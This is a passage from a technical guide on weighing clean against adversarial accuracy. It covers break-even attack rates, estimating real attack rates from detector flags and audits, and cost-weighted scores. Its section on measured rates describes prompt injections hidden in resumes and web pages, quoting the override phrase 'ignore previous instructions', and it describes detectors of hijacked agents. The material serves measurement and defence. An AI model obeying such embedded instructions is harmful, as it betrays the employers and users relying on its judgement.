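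| SCORE | 82.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| RSLAD | 82.3% | 74.1% | 60.9% |

The reason is easier to see on a graph that plots each model as a point, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and robust accuracy on the vertical axis. At a given π, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line with slope −(1 − π)/π. If this line slides up and to the right without changing slope, the last model it touches is the best one. As π rises from 0 to 1, the line turns from vertical to horizontal, and the best model shifts from the one with the highest clean accuracy to the one with the highest robust accuracy.

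The last point is always a corner of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. At SCORE's clean accuracy of 84.43%, the hull's edge between B-MTARD and RSLAD is at a robust accuracy of 50.61%, above SCORE's 49.25%.

An operator could build the system represented by the point on the edge by sending each input to B-MTARD with probability 10.5% and to RSLAD otherwise. The expected clean accuracy is 84.43%. Robust accuracy is at least 50.61% if the attacker has one attempt, because the worst-case altered image for one network may not be the worst case for the other. An attacker who can resubmit the same image until it reaches the weaker network would succeed more often.

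The score of such a mixture, computed from the two measured robust accuracies, is the average of the two models' scores, weighted by how often each is used, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. SCORE has the same clean accuracy as the mixture but lower robust accuracy, so it must score below B-MTARD or RSLAD at every attack rate above zero. At zero, the undefended network scores highest.

SCORE comes closest at the attack rate where B-MTARD and RSLAD tie, where it trails them by 0.74 points. That gap is small given the error bars on 10,000 test images and the variation between training runs. These data give an operator no reason to prefer this particular SCORE network, but they are only weak evidence against SCORE as a training method.

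### How far the break-even rate moves under other attacks

Zhao and colleagues also tested the networks with four weaker attacks. FGSM is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Two versions of PGD take 20 steps, with step sizes of 0.003 and 2/255 of the brightness range. CW takes 30 steps and uses a loss that compares the score of the correct class with those of the others. The choice of attack can reverse the order of two models, as MTARD and RSLAD show at π = 0.5:

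| Attack | S of MTARD | S of RSLAD | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.28% | 72.20% | none: MTARD better on both |
| PGD, small steps | 70.48% | 69.86% | 61.3% |
| PGD, large steps | 69.05% | 68.97% | 51.2% |
| CW | 67.97% | 68.33% | 45.1% |
| AutoAttack | 66.77% | 67.49% | 41.2% |

MTARD's robust accuracy is 15.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under FGSM, while RSLAD's is 9.4 points lower. A weak attack therefore overstates MTARD's robustness more than RSLAD's, and the break-even attack rate falls as the attacks get stronger. At equal weights, MTARD scores higher under PGD, but RSLAD scores higher under AutoAttack.

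The attack rate at which B-MTARD replaces the undefended network as the best of the ten versions hardly changes with the type of attack. It is 12.9% under FGSM, 11.8% under AutoAttack, and between 10.5% and 11.3% under CW and the two PGD attacks. The rate at which B-MTARD loses the lead varies much more. RSLAD replaces it at 54.3% under AutoAttack and 60.1% under CW, while ABSLD replaces it under PGD, at 62.8% with large steps and 74.6% with small ones. Under FGSM, B-MTARD has the highest robust accuracy of all ten, so it keeps the lead up to π = 1.

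This difference follows from the formula. If Δr is wrong by one percentage point, π* is wrong by about π*/(Δc + Δr) percentage points. For the undefended network and B-MTARD, Δc + Δr is 53.81 points, so the error in π* is only about 0.2 points. For B-MTARD and RSLAD, Δc + Δr is 7.75 points, so the error is about 7 points. Sampling alone could cause an error of half a point in Δr in either direction, which would put the second break-even rate anywhere from 51.0% to 58.1%. The decision whether to defend at all is therefore much less sensitive to such errors than the choice between two similar defences.

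The break-even rates also depend on the threat model. Zhao and colleagues ran four black-box attacks. In two, they tested the student on images altered to fool the robust teacher. In the other two, the attacker could query the student up to 100 times per image. B-MTARD had the highest clean accuracy of the nine defences and the highest robust accuracy under all four attacks, so it would be the best of the nine at any attack rate. But AutoAttack's Square Attack can use 5,000 queries, and the second break-even rate might reappear if the attacker were allowed more than 100.

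### Choosing the settings of one defence

The same calculation applies to different settings of a single defence. In B-MTARD, β controls how strongly training corrects an imbalance between the two teachers. Zhao and colleagues chose β = 1 after comparing four values with clean and attacked accuracy weighted equally. Under CW, β = 1 gives c = 88.20% and r = 49.88%, while β = 4 gives c = 89.10% and r = 48.61%. The two settings score equally at an attack rate of 0.90/(0.90 + 1.27) = 41.5%.

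At π = 0.5, β = 1 is the better choice by a small margin. At π = 0.2, β = 4 scores 81.0% and β = 1 scores 80.5%. The break-even rate is 35.0% under PGD with large steps and 39.8% with small steps, so β = 4 is better under all three attacks for an operator who expects attackers to control a fifth of the inputs. These differences are small, and repeated training runs might change them.

For every method, Zhao and colleagues also kept the checkpoint (the network's saved state at one point in training) that scored highest when clean and robust accuracy were weighted equally. An operator who expects few attacks might prefer a checkpoint with higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. The published rows may therefore understate what each method can achieve at attack rates far from 50%. Researchers can avoid this by publishing both accuracies for several checkpoints and settings, so that readers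 can apply the formula to all of them.

### The 17% break-even rate

Samsinger and colleagues opened their paper with a break-even rate of about 17%, based on the larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Adversarial training lowers that network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points, from 95.2% to 87.3%, and raises its attacked accuracy by 42.3 points, from 3.5% to 45.8%. These figures give a break-even rate of 7.9/(7.9 + 42.3) = 15.7%. If the undefended network got every attacked image wrong, the rate would be 14.7%.

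A rate of 17% would require the undefended network's attacked accuracy to be about 7.2%, twice the reported value, with the other three figures unchanged. The published accuracies support a rate nearer 16%. This difference would not change the choice for an operator who expects 5% or 40% of inputs to be attacks.

Samsinger and colleagues drew a second graph for a kind of adversarial training that needs less computation because it reuses each batch of training images m times. The undefended network scores highest at attack rates up to about 10%, the version with m = 2 up to about 30%, and the version with m = 8 above that. The versions with m = 4 and m = 10 never score highest, and Samsinger and colleagues call them "strictly dominated". In game theory, this term covers options that are worse than a single alternative and options that, like SCORE, are worse than a random mixture of others.

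They suspect that attackers control much less than 45% of inputs in practice, and perhaps as little as 1%. At 1%, a defence would not be justified in either of their two examples if all errors were equally bad.

### The 7.1% rate for adversarial logit pairing

The plot that Gilmer and colleagues reprinted in July 2018 gives a lower break-even rate for a defence on ImageNet, a much harder dataset. According to its caption, adversarial logit pairing is preferable to an undefended network if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. Kannan and colleagues reported that their defence had a clean accuracy of 72%, and that accuracy under white-box attack was 27.9% with the defence and 0.7% without it. If the plot uses these figures, Δr is 27.2 points, and a break-even rate of 7.1% implies that Δc is about 2.1 points, which would put the undefended network's clean accuracy at about 74.1%.

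The third model in the plot, M-PGD, is an ImageNet version of adversarial training that learns from a mixture of clean and attacked images. It is more accurate than logit pairing on clean images and than the undefended network on attacked ones. But according to the caption it is never the preferred choice, which puts it in the same position as SCORE. Its attacked accuracy is 3.9%, only 3.2 points above the undefended network's. By the same arithmetic, it could have come first at some attack rate only if it had lost less than about a quarter of a point of clean accuracy.

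In the same month, Engstrom and colleagues published the attack that reduced the accuracy of logit pairing to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10 steps in their attacks. Engstrom and colleagues first ran the defence's evaluation code and found that accuracy fell substantially when they increased the steps from 20 to 100. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. The defence had made the loss more uneven around each image, so the attack needed more steps to find an error, but the errors were still there. The attack produced the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of images. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

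This almost eliminates the case for the defence. If the undefended network is still 0.7% accurate under attack, it is more accurate than logit pairing on both clean and attacked inputs, and there is no break-even rate. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the 0.7% comes from weaker attacks, and Engstrom and colleagues found that both networks had roughly 0% accuracy under their stronger ones. If the undefended network's attacked accuracy is exactly zero, Δr is 0.6 points, or six more correct answers per thousand attacked inputs, and the break-even rate is 2.1/(2.1 + 0.6), or about 78%.

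The corrected rate combines results from different networks. Engstrom and colleagues attacked the models that Kannan and colleagues had released, and Kannan and colleagues replied that their published results came from other, unreleased models. Those models may have been more robust. But an operator in 2018 could only have deployed the released models or trained a new one by the same method, and the only available models trained that way had failed.

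The stronger attack changes π* much more here than switching from PGD to AutoAttack did on the CIFAR-10 networks. It removed nearly all of a 27-point advantage, whereas AutoAttack took a few points from an advantage of about 50 points over the undefended network.

### Break-even rates for the current leaders

Both accuracies have risen a lot since these examples. In April 2026, the first-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It is better than B-MTARD and RSLAD on both accuracies, so an operator who can run it would prefer it to either of them at any attack rate.

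The second-ranked model adds an operation called MeanSparse to the first, which removes small variations in the network's internal signals that an attacker might otherwise exploit. Its clean accuracy is 93.60%, 0.08 points lower than the first-ranked model's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, 1.57 points higher. On these figures, it should overtake the first-ranked model at an attack rate of only 4.8%.

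Under the strongest attack that RobustBench lists for MeanSparse, however, its robust accuracy is only 73.10%. This attack replaces the added operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, so the operation no longer hides the direction in which to change the image. At 73.10%, MeanSparse is worse than the first-ranked model on both accuracies, so its combined score is lower at every attack rate.

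The CIFAR-100 leaderboard on RobustBench shows the same reversal. The leader has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its MeanSparse version has 75.13% and 44.78%, so the break-even rate is 4.1%. With the best known attacks, the robust accuracies are 42.66% and 42.25%, and the MeanSparse version is again worse on both clean and robust accuracy. Since Δc is less than a tenth of a point in each case, the choice of model depends almost entirely on whether Δr is positive, and AutoAttack alone gave the wrong sign both times.

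Defending a model is now justified at a much lower attack rate than before. Compared with the undefended network of Mądry and colleagues, the current CIFAR-10 leader has 1.5 points less clean accuracy and about 70 points more robust accuracy, so it breaks even at an attack rate of 2.1%. Their own defence broke even at 15.7%. But a 2017 network is a weak comparison for a model of this size, and a better undefended network would raise the rate. The leader would break even at 4.3% against a network with 97% clean accuracy and no robustness, and at 6.7% if that network had 99% clean accuracy.

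The choice of undefended model matters even more on CIFAR-100, where robust models still get most attacked images wrong. The leader's clean accuracy of 75.22% is slightly higher than the 75.18% of the undefended ResNet-18 that Zhao and colleagues trained, so that network would never be the better choice. Their larger undefended network has 76.65% clean accuracy, which gives a break-even rate of 3.2%. With an undefended model at 85% clean accuracy, the rate would be 18.6%. The evaluator should therefore compare a defence with the most accurate undefended model the operator could run, even if the defence's own paper used a weaker one.

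## Estimating how often attacks occur

To use a break-even rate, an operator needs an estimate of the real attack rate. The best evidence is usually the system's own logs, and rates measured elsewhere can serve as a starting point. Both are easy to misread because an attack rate can be measured per request, session, user, page or website.

### Requests, sessions or users

Suppose that 1% of a service's users are attackers who send 50 requests each, while the other 99% send 5 each. For every 100 users, the attacker sends 50 requests and the others send 495 in total. The attack rate π is then 1% by user but 50/545, or about 9.2%, by request. If each attacker spreads the requests over two sessions and everyone else uses one, π is about 2% by session. A defence that raises the combined score only when π is above 5% would look justified if π is measured by request, but not by user or session.

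π should use the same unit as the two accuracies. Image benchmarks measure c and r per input, so π should be a share of inputs. Counting users is reasonable when one success is all an attacker needs, but then r must be the share of attackers whose every attempt fails. A model that withstands 90% of individual attempts withstands all of 50 independent attempts only 0.5% of the time. Attackers tend to need several attempts. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that attackers seldom succeeded the first time, even when they knew every component.

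The choice of unit also affects counts of prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a web page or document to steer a language model that reads it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or 8 per million, and on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or 11 per million. In their full collection, which adds results from two other search services, one wording appears on 1,463 pages of just two hosts, while another appears on 1,019 pages of 1,018 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues consider hosts more meaningful to count when the site's operator placed the text, since one decision can affect thousands of pages. Pages are a useful second measure when many people post independently on the same host, as on a jobs board.

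The operator of a web-browsing agent needs a different figure, the share of pages read by the agent that contain an attack. If the agent read 20 pages per task and picked them as Common Crawl does, about 0.016% of tasks would include an injected page. The real share could be much higher, because agents pick pages differently and attackers put their text where they expect agents to find it.

### Correcting a detector's flag rate

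Few operators can read every input, so most count the inputs that an automated detector flags. Let d be the detection rate, the share of attacks that the detector flags, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of benign inputs that it flags. By the law of total probability, the detector flags a share q of all inputs:

q = dπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists use this formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way.

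Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks, raises false alarms on 1% of benign inputs, and monitors a system where 0.1% of inputs are attacks. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 99 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 benign inputs. The flag rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the attack rate, and only 9% of the flagged inputs are attacks. Epidemiologists call this 9% the positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives a formula for it, which is dπ/q in the notation used here.

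The correction recovers the true 0.1% from the flag rate only if the operator knows f very precisely. Entering f as 0.9% instead of 1% doubles the estimate to 0.2%, and entering 1.1% puts it just below zero. An error in d matters far less, since entering 89% instead of 99% raises the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%. An operator who expects few attacks should therefore put most of the labelling effort into benign inputs. Even then, 10,000 labelled benign inputs give f a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, as large as the attack rate itself. Reducing that error to a tenth of the attack rate would take about a million labelled benign inputs.

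Published detectors are usually worse than the one in this example. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests prompt injection detectors. When one input in ten is an injection, 89.3% of the inputs flagged by its fine-tuned DeBERTa model are injections. The share falls to 43.1% when one input in a hundred is an injection, and to 7.0% when one in a thousand is.

The false-alarm rate also changes with the traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers detectors that look for language model agents under an attacker's control. One of them ranks a random hijacked run above a random normal one 87.9% of the time. But at a threshold set to catch 80% of hijackings, only 7.6% of its flags are correct if attackers hijack 2% of runs. That share is 11.7% when all the other runs are ordinary, and 3.9% when they are all "hard negatives", which are not hijacked but are hard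 to tell apart from runs that are. These figures imply that the detector flags hard negatives about 3.3 times as often as ordinary runs.

A simple word-counting detector in *PIDS-Bench* suggests why the false-alarm rate f can depend on the traffic. The words that weigh most towards an "injection" verdict include "tool", "system", "internal" and "instructions", which software developers use all the time. If the operator measured f on general conversation and applied it to developers' requests, the formula would count the extra false alarms as attacks. The labelled benign inputs used to measure f should therefore come from the same traffic as the flags.

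A detector can also flag too few inputs. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested existing detectors on 10,000 real resumes, 100 of which contained hidden text meant to influence automated screening. PromptArmor caught 7 of the 100 and raised about 5 false alarms, so it flagged 0.12% of the resumes when the true rate was 1%. DataSentinel caught 87 but also flagged about 97% of the resumes without hidden text. When d is smaller than f, as it is for DataSentinel, a resume without a flag is more likely to contain an attack than one with a flag, and the detector is unsuitable for estimating π.

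The estimate becomes unstable well before d and f are equal, because dividing by a small d − f magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the confidence interval can then widen sharply. If the flag rate is below the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces with zero. This zero means only that the detector could not distinguish the attack rate from zero.

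The problem is worse when a detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations from a deployed transaction agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23. No correction can recover those defects from a flag rate of zero. The paper also shows that the formula can be given mismatched units. Its detection rate of about 20% refers to patterns of defects, while its flag rate refers to single turns of conversation, so the paper treats its corrected figures as rough orders of magnitude.

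Flags may also be missing because the filters were off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors. An operator who included such a period in the logs would count it as free of attacks.

### Auditing what the detector missed

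The detection rate is hard to measure because the operator can only test it on known attacks, and the attacks that matter most here are unknown. The operator can avoid this problem by having people review a random sample of the unflagged inputs as well as the flagged ones. The attack rate is then the average of the shares of real attacks found in the two groups, weighted by group size, and calculating it doesn't require d or f.

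Zhang and colleagues did this for resumes, using two detectors of their own. The first looks for text that is tiny, nearly the same colour as its background or otherwise invisible, and asks a language model whether it is an attempt at manipulation. The second gives a model both the page images and the text that software extracts from the file, and asks which text a human reader would not see. Both detectors processed 62,029 resumes successfully:

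| Flagged by | Resumes | Reviewed | Confirmed | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 | 517 |
| Only the first | 276 | 100 | 60 | 166 |
| Only the second | 85 | 85 | 41 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates add up to 724 resumes, or 1.17%. The last row is the weak point because its estimate for 61,151 resumes rests on 100 reviews. If a share p of those resumes contained hidden text, the chance of finding none in n random reviews would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on p. With n = 100, the bound is 3%, or about 1,830 missed resumes. Adding them to the 724 gives 4.1%, three and a half times the estimate. If reviewers had read 3,000 unflagged resumes and found no hidden text, the same calculation would have given about 1.3%.

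The overlap between the two detectors gives another estimate, by a method ecologists use to count animals. If the detectors missed cases independently, the number that both missed would be about 166 × 41/517, or 13. This is probably too low. Both detectors search for text that people cannot see, and both used GPT-5, so if one misses an injection, the other is more likely to miss it too.

The bound of 3/n assumes that the n reviewed inputs are independent, but requests from one user are not, because an attacker's requests arrive together. If 3,000 clean requests come from only 600 users, the cautious calculation uses n = 600, which gives 0.5% instead of 0.1%. For the same reason, a confidence interval for π should come from resampling whole users. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* similarly resamples whole scientific papers, each of which supplies many of the items its classifier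 judges. Each of its 10,000 repetitions also redraws the classifier's two error rates, so the interval reflects the uncertainty in those rates as well.

### Starting from a prior

An operator with a new system has no logs to audit but usually has some idea of the attack rate. A beta distribution is a convenient way to express it. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and carries as much weight as a sample of a + b inputs that contained a attacks. If an audit then finds k attacks among n random inputs, the updated distribution is

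Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

and its mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n).

For example, a Beta(1, 99) prior has a mean of 1%. If an audit of 1,000 requests finds 3 attacks, the posterior is Beta(4, 1096), with a mean of 0.36%. With a Beta(10, 90) prior, which has a mean of 10%, the same audit gives Beta(13, 1087), with a mean of 1.2%, about four times the rate in the audit. Both priors count as much as 100 inputs, but the second includes ten imaginary attacks, which outnumber the three real ones. When attacks are rare, the operator should therefore compare a with the number of attacks the audit is likely to find, as well as a + b with the number of inputs.

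Rates measured on other systems can suggest the prior's mean, but they deserve little weight. The resume estimate of about 1% comes from more than 60,000 documents, but another company's rate might be very different. A Beta(1, 99) prior has a mean of 1%, and a modest audit can override it. An operator with no opinion can start from Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely. If an audit of n inputs finds no attacks, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the bound of 3/n.

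The operator can also put priors on a detector's d and f and update all three distributions together. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, most of the standard confidence intervals it considers for the Rogan–Gladen estimate treat d and f as known exactly. The interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed allows for errors in d and f but performs poorly. A Bayesian calculation also allows for these errors, and it cannot give a negative attack rate.

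### Why the expected score needs only the mean

An operator who is unsure about π might expect to need the whole distribution to compute the score. The mean is enough. Let E denote the average over the operator's distribution for π. If c and r are the same whatever π turns out to be, then

E[S] = E[(1 − π)c + πr] = E[c − π(c − r)] = c − E[π](c − r)

The last expression is S evaluated at the mean of π. A model's expected score is therefore the same whether π is known to be 10% or is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. To choose the model with the highest expected score, the operator can compare the mean with the break-even rate and ignore the spread of π.

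The proof breaks down if r varies along with π. Suppose that in half of all weeks 2% of inputs are attacks and the model gets 60% of them right, while in the other weeks an organised campaign raises the rate to 18% and the model gets only 40% right. The averages are π = 10% and r = 50%, which would contribute 5 percentage points to S. The actual contribution is the average of 0.02 × 60% and 0.18 × 40%, which is 4.2 points. In general, E[πr] equals E[π]E[r] plus the covariance of π and r, and the covariance is negative when attacks are both more frequent and stronger at the same time. An operator with logs from such periods can avoid the error by computing r over all attacked inputs together, instead of averaging the weekly figures. (If π depends on which model the operator deploys, each model needs its own mean.)

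### When the spread still matters

Operators who care less about the average result than about avoiding a choice that turns out badly can use minimax regret. A model's regret at a given attack rate π is the best available score at that rate minus the model's own score. The operator chooses the model whose largest regret, over all the attack rates considered possible, is smallest.

Suppose that π lies somewhere between 0 and 0.3 with a mean of 0.1, and that the choice is between the undefended CIFAR-10 network and B-MTARD, which break even at 11.8%:

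| | Undefended | B-MTARD |
|---|---|---|
| S at π = 0 | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| S at the mean, π = 0.1 | 85.1% | 84.1% |
| S at π = 0.3 | 66.2% | 76.0% |
| Largest regret | 9.8 points | 6.4 points |

The undefended network's expected score is one point higher than B-MTARD's. But it can score up to 9.8 points below B-MTARD, if π is 0.3, while B-MTARD can score at most 6.4 points below the undefended network, if π is 0. B-MTARD is therefore the better choice under minimax regret.

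With two models, the difference between their scores is a straight line in π, so each model's largest regret occurs at one end of the range. These two regrets are equal when the break-even rate is halfway between the ends. Minimax regret therefore chooses whichever model scores higher at the midpoint, which here is 15%.

This makes the rule very sensitive to the highest rate the operator considers possible. With a range from 0 to 20%, the midpoint is 10% and the undefended network wins under both rules. The choice switches when the upper end reaches 23.7%, and few operators could say whether 20% or 25% is the right limit. The rule also ignores how likely each rate is. It is easiest to defend when the operator can justify a range but has no sensible way to assign probabilities within it. An operator with a few audits can estimate the mean rate, and has less reason to base the choice on an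 extreme case.

The spread also determines how much an operator gains by learning π before choosing a model. Suppose that π is 0 with probability two thirds and 0.3 with probability one third, again with a mean of 0.1. An operator who must choose now should deploy the undefended network and expect a score of 85.1%. An operator who could learn π first would use B-MTARD only when π is 0.3, and would expect 88.4%. Learning π therefore raises the expected score by 3.3 points, several times the one-point difference between the models at the mean. If every plausible value of π were below 11.8%, learning it would gain nothing, because the choice would stay the same.

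### Rates measured in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent measurements concern language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Anthropic's filters flag queries to Claude as attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Independent obtained estimates for resumes from the staffing company ManpowerGroup and the hiring platform Greenhouse. The table combines these figures with those from the resume and web studies.

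| What was counted | Rate and unit | Detection method | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a candidate-matching system, July 2024 to November 2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.19% of resumes | Visual rules, then a language model | False alarms raise it, missed cases lower it |
| Hidden text in employers' applicant-tracking systems, 2019 to 2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.91% of resumes | The same | The same, with no separate audit |
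| Hidden text found by ManpowerGroup (The Independent) | About 10% of resumes scanned by its AI system | The company's own scan | Too high for resumes in general |
| Hidden text found by Greenhouse (The Independent) | 1% of applications | The company's own estimate | Unknown |
| Injections on the public web, October 2025 (Khodayari and colleagues) | 0.0008% of pages, 0.0011% of hosts | Keywords, then human review | Too low, since unusual wording escapes |
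| Weapons-related flags on Claude traffic, December 2025 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.05% of queries | Automated filters | Includes false alarms, omits missed attacks and all other topics |

The resume figures are the best supported but need some adjustment. Zhang and colleagues call them conservative lower bounds because their detector misses some cases, but it also raises false alarms. It flagged 1.28% of resumes in the audited group, where the true rate was 1.17% according to the audit, or higher if both detectors missed some of the same cases. ManpowerGroup's 10% is not evidence of a much higher overall rate, since the company's head of AI solutions believes that only a "single digit percentage" of all resumes contain hidden text.

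The estimated attack rate for resumes can change by a factor of ten or more depending on what the threat model counts as an attack. In both collections, over 90% of the hidden text consists of keywords such as lists of skills, and only 9.5% and 4.3% of the cases contain instructions to the model. If an evaluator measured r with hidden commands such as "ignore previous instructions", the matching attack rates are about 0.11% and 0.04% of resumes. Applicants were hiding keywords as early as 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening.

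The same data show that the number of attacks can grow without the attack rate growing. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a summary from Duke University, reports that the number of attacks rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Over the same months, the share of resumes with hidden text fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. These figures can both be right if the total number of resumes grew about tenfold. The score depends on the share, although the number of attacks determines how much work reviewers have.

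Khodayari and colleagues confirmed fewer than half of the keyword matches in Common Crawl (12,075 of 27,860). Many of the false matches came from tutorials or articles about prompt injection. Website owners wrote thousands of the confirmed cases to protect their content or to identify automated visitors, and these are not attacks under most threat models.

Google searched the same archive using pattern matching, its Gemini model and human review, and reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the rate. A percentage change is easier to measure than a rate, because a detector that misses a constant share of attacks still gets the change right. But the archive's monthly snapshots vary between two and three billion pages, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for their size. The archive also leaves out most social media.

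For chat traffic, the flag rate depends mainly on the filter. An earlier version of Anthropic's system refused 0.38% of queries, and the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compare flagged between 0.036% and 0.073%. In the newest system, a first stage that takes little compute passes 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, so counting first-stage flags would overstate the system's 0.05% flag rate by a factor of 110. If the detection rate d is known, the flag rate q still gives an upper bound on π, because dπ cannot exceed q and so π cannot exceed q/d. If the newest filter caught at least half of the attacks in real traffic, at most 0.1% of queries would be attacks of this kind.

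Public chat logs are a poor substitute for an operator's own logs when estimating how often attacks occur. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a widely used collection of a million conversations from 2023, comes from websites where people went to test and compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that such sessions contain more adversarial and explicit prompts near the start. An attack rate computed from these logs would probably be too high for a customer service assistant.

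### Where a usable rate is missing

Calculating an attack rate requires a total as well as a count of attacks. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal (Anthropic, 2026), but these figures do not include the total number of accounts. The bans also cover many kinds of violation, including use from unsupported regions, and an account may have sent one request or thousands.

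In fraud and malware screening, the share of malicious inputs may differ from π. A bank can count fraudulent payments once customers report them, but the fraud rate equals π only if r is the accuracy on real fraud, disguised or not. If the evaluator measured r on payments altered to fool the model, π should include only frauds disguised that way, and the bank can't identify those from customers' reports.

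The evidence is thinnest for the tiny pixel changes that image benchmarks use. Evtimov and colleagues judged in 2020 that such attacks were not a significant concern for deployed systems, and that much less sophisticated ones were more probable. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, also found little evidence of attacks on machine learning models in practice. Neither paper gives a measured rate. An audit could not easily measure the rate, because reviewers cannot see a change of 8/255. The operator would need a detector with a false-alarm rate low enough for the correction to work.

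Raff and colleagues therefore assume an attack rate of 1% in their example. They also assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the robust one, so attacks don't change the robust model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate without attacks, the robust one must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building, a loss of at most 0.95 points. Real defences do not stop every attack, so the acceptable loss is smaller in practice.

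The current CIFAR-10 leader outscores even an undefended network from 2017 only when the attack rate exceeds 2.1%. If image classifiers faced attack rates like those measured for resumes, and all errors counted equally, the undefended network would be the better choice. A tenfold difference between the attack rate per user and the rate per request would be enough to reverse that result.

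## Weighting errors by their cost

If attackers control at most 1% of inputs, a defence that breaks even at an attack rate of 11.8% looks unjustified, assuming that mistakes on attacked and benign inputs do equal harm. But when a bank's voice-recognition system wrongly rejects a customer, it annoys them, whereas accepting a fraudster may lose the bank the contents of the account. When the harms differ, the weight on robust accuracy should depend on both the attack rate and the harm each kind of error does.

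### Deriving the weight

Let L_b be the cost of an error on a benign input and L_a the cost of an error on an attacked one. If right answers cost nothing, a model's expected cost per input is

K = (1 − π)L_b(1 − c) + πL_a(1 − r)

A model that got everything wrong would cost (1 − π)L_b + πL_a per input. Dividing K by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a cost-weighted score:

S_w = (1 − w)c + wr, where w = πL_a / (πL_a + (1 − π)L_b)

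The weight's odds, w/(1 − w), equal the odds of an attack, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the cost ratio, L_a/L_b. If the two costs are equal, w equals π. Drummond and Holte (2005) derived the same weight for two-class classifiers in *Cost Curves* and named it "probability times cost".

Suppose that one input in a thousand is an attack and that an error on it costs 200 times as much as an ordinary error. Then w = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.999), or about 16.7%. This is above 11.8%, so the operator should prefer B-MTARD, the distilled CIFAR-10 network of Zhao and colleagues, to the undefended one. The choice changes when w equals the break-even attack rate, which happens at a cost ratio of

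R* = (Δc/Δr) × (1 − π)/π

For these two networks, Δc/Δr is 6.37/47.44. At π = 0.1%, the defence is worth having if an error on an attacked input is more than about 134 times as bad as an error on a clean one.

A weight reported without its two components is hard to interpret. A weight of 50% could mean that half of all inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, or that 1% are attacks and each successful attack costs 99 times as much as an ordinary error. A reader who faces fewer attacks than the weight was chosen for cannot adjust it without knowing both components. The same is true of a trade-off parameter λ that researchers choose directly.

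### A scaled cost instead of an accuracy

When the weight includes costs, S_w no longer gives the share of inputs the model will get right. The table shows this for 1,000 inputs at π = 0.1%, with L_b = $1 and L_a = $200.

| | Undefended | B-MTARD |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of errors on 999 benign inputs | $54 | $118 |
| Expected cost of errors on one attacked input | $200 | $105 |
| Total | $254 | $223 |
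| Share of the maximum cost, $1,199 | 21.2% | 18.6% |
| S_w | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| Inputs the model gets right | 94.5% | 88.2% |

B-MTARD has the higher score, although it gets about 63 fewer inputs right per thousand. Reporting 81.4% as B-MTARD's accuracy would be wrong by almost seven percentage points.

The score also doesn't measure absolute cost. Drummond and Holte point out that multiplying both costs by ten changes the absolute cost but not the scaled one. The operator can convert the difference between two scores to dollars by multiplying it by the maximum cost. Here, 2.6% of $1,199 is a saving of about $31 per thousand inputs.

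### How speech researchers state both numbers

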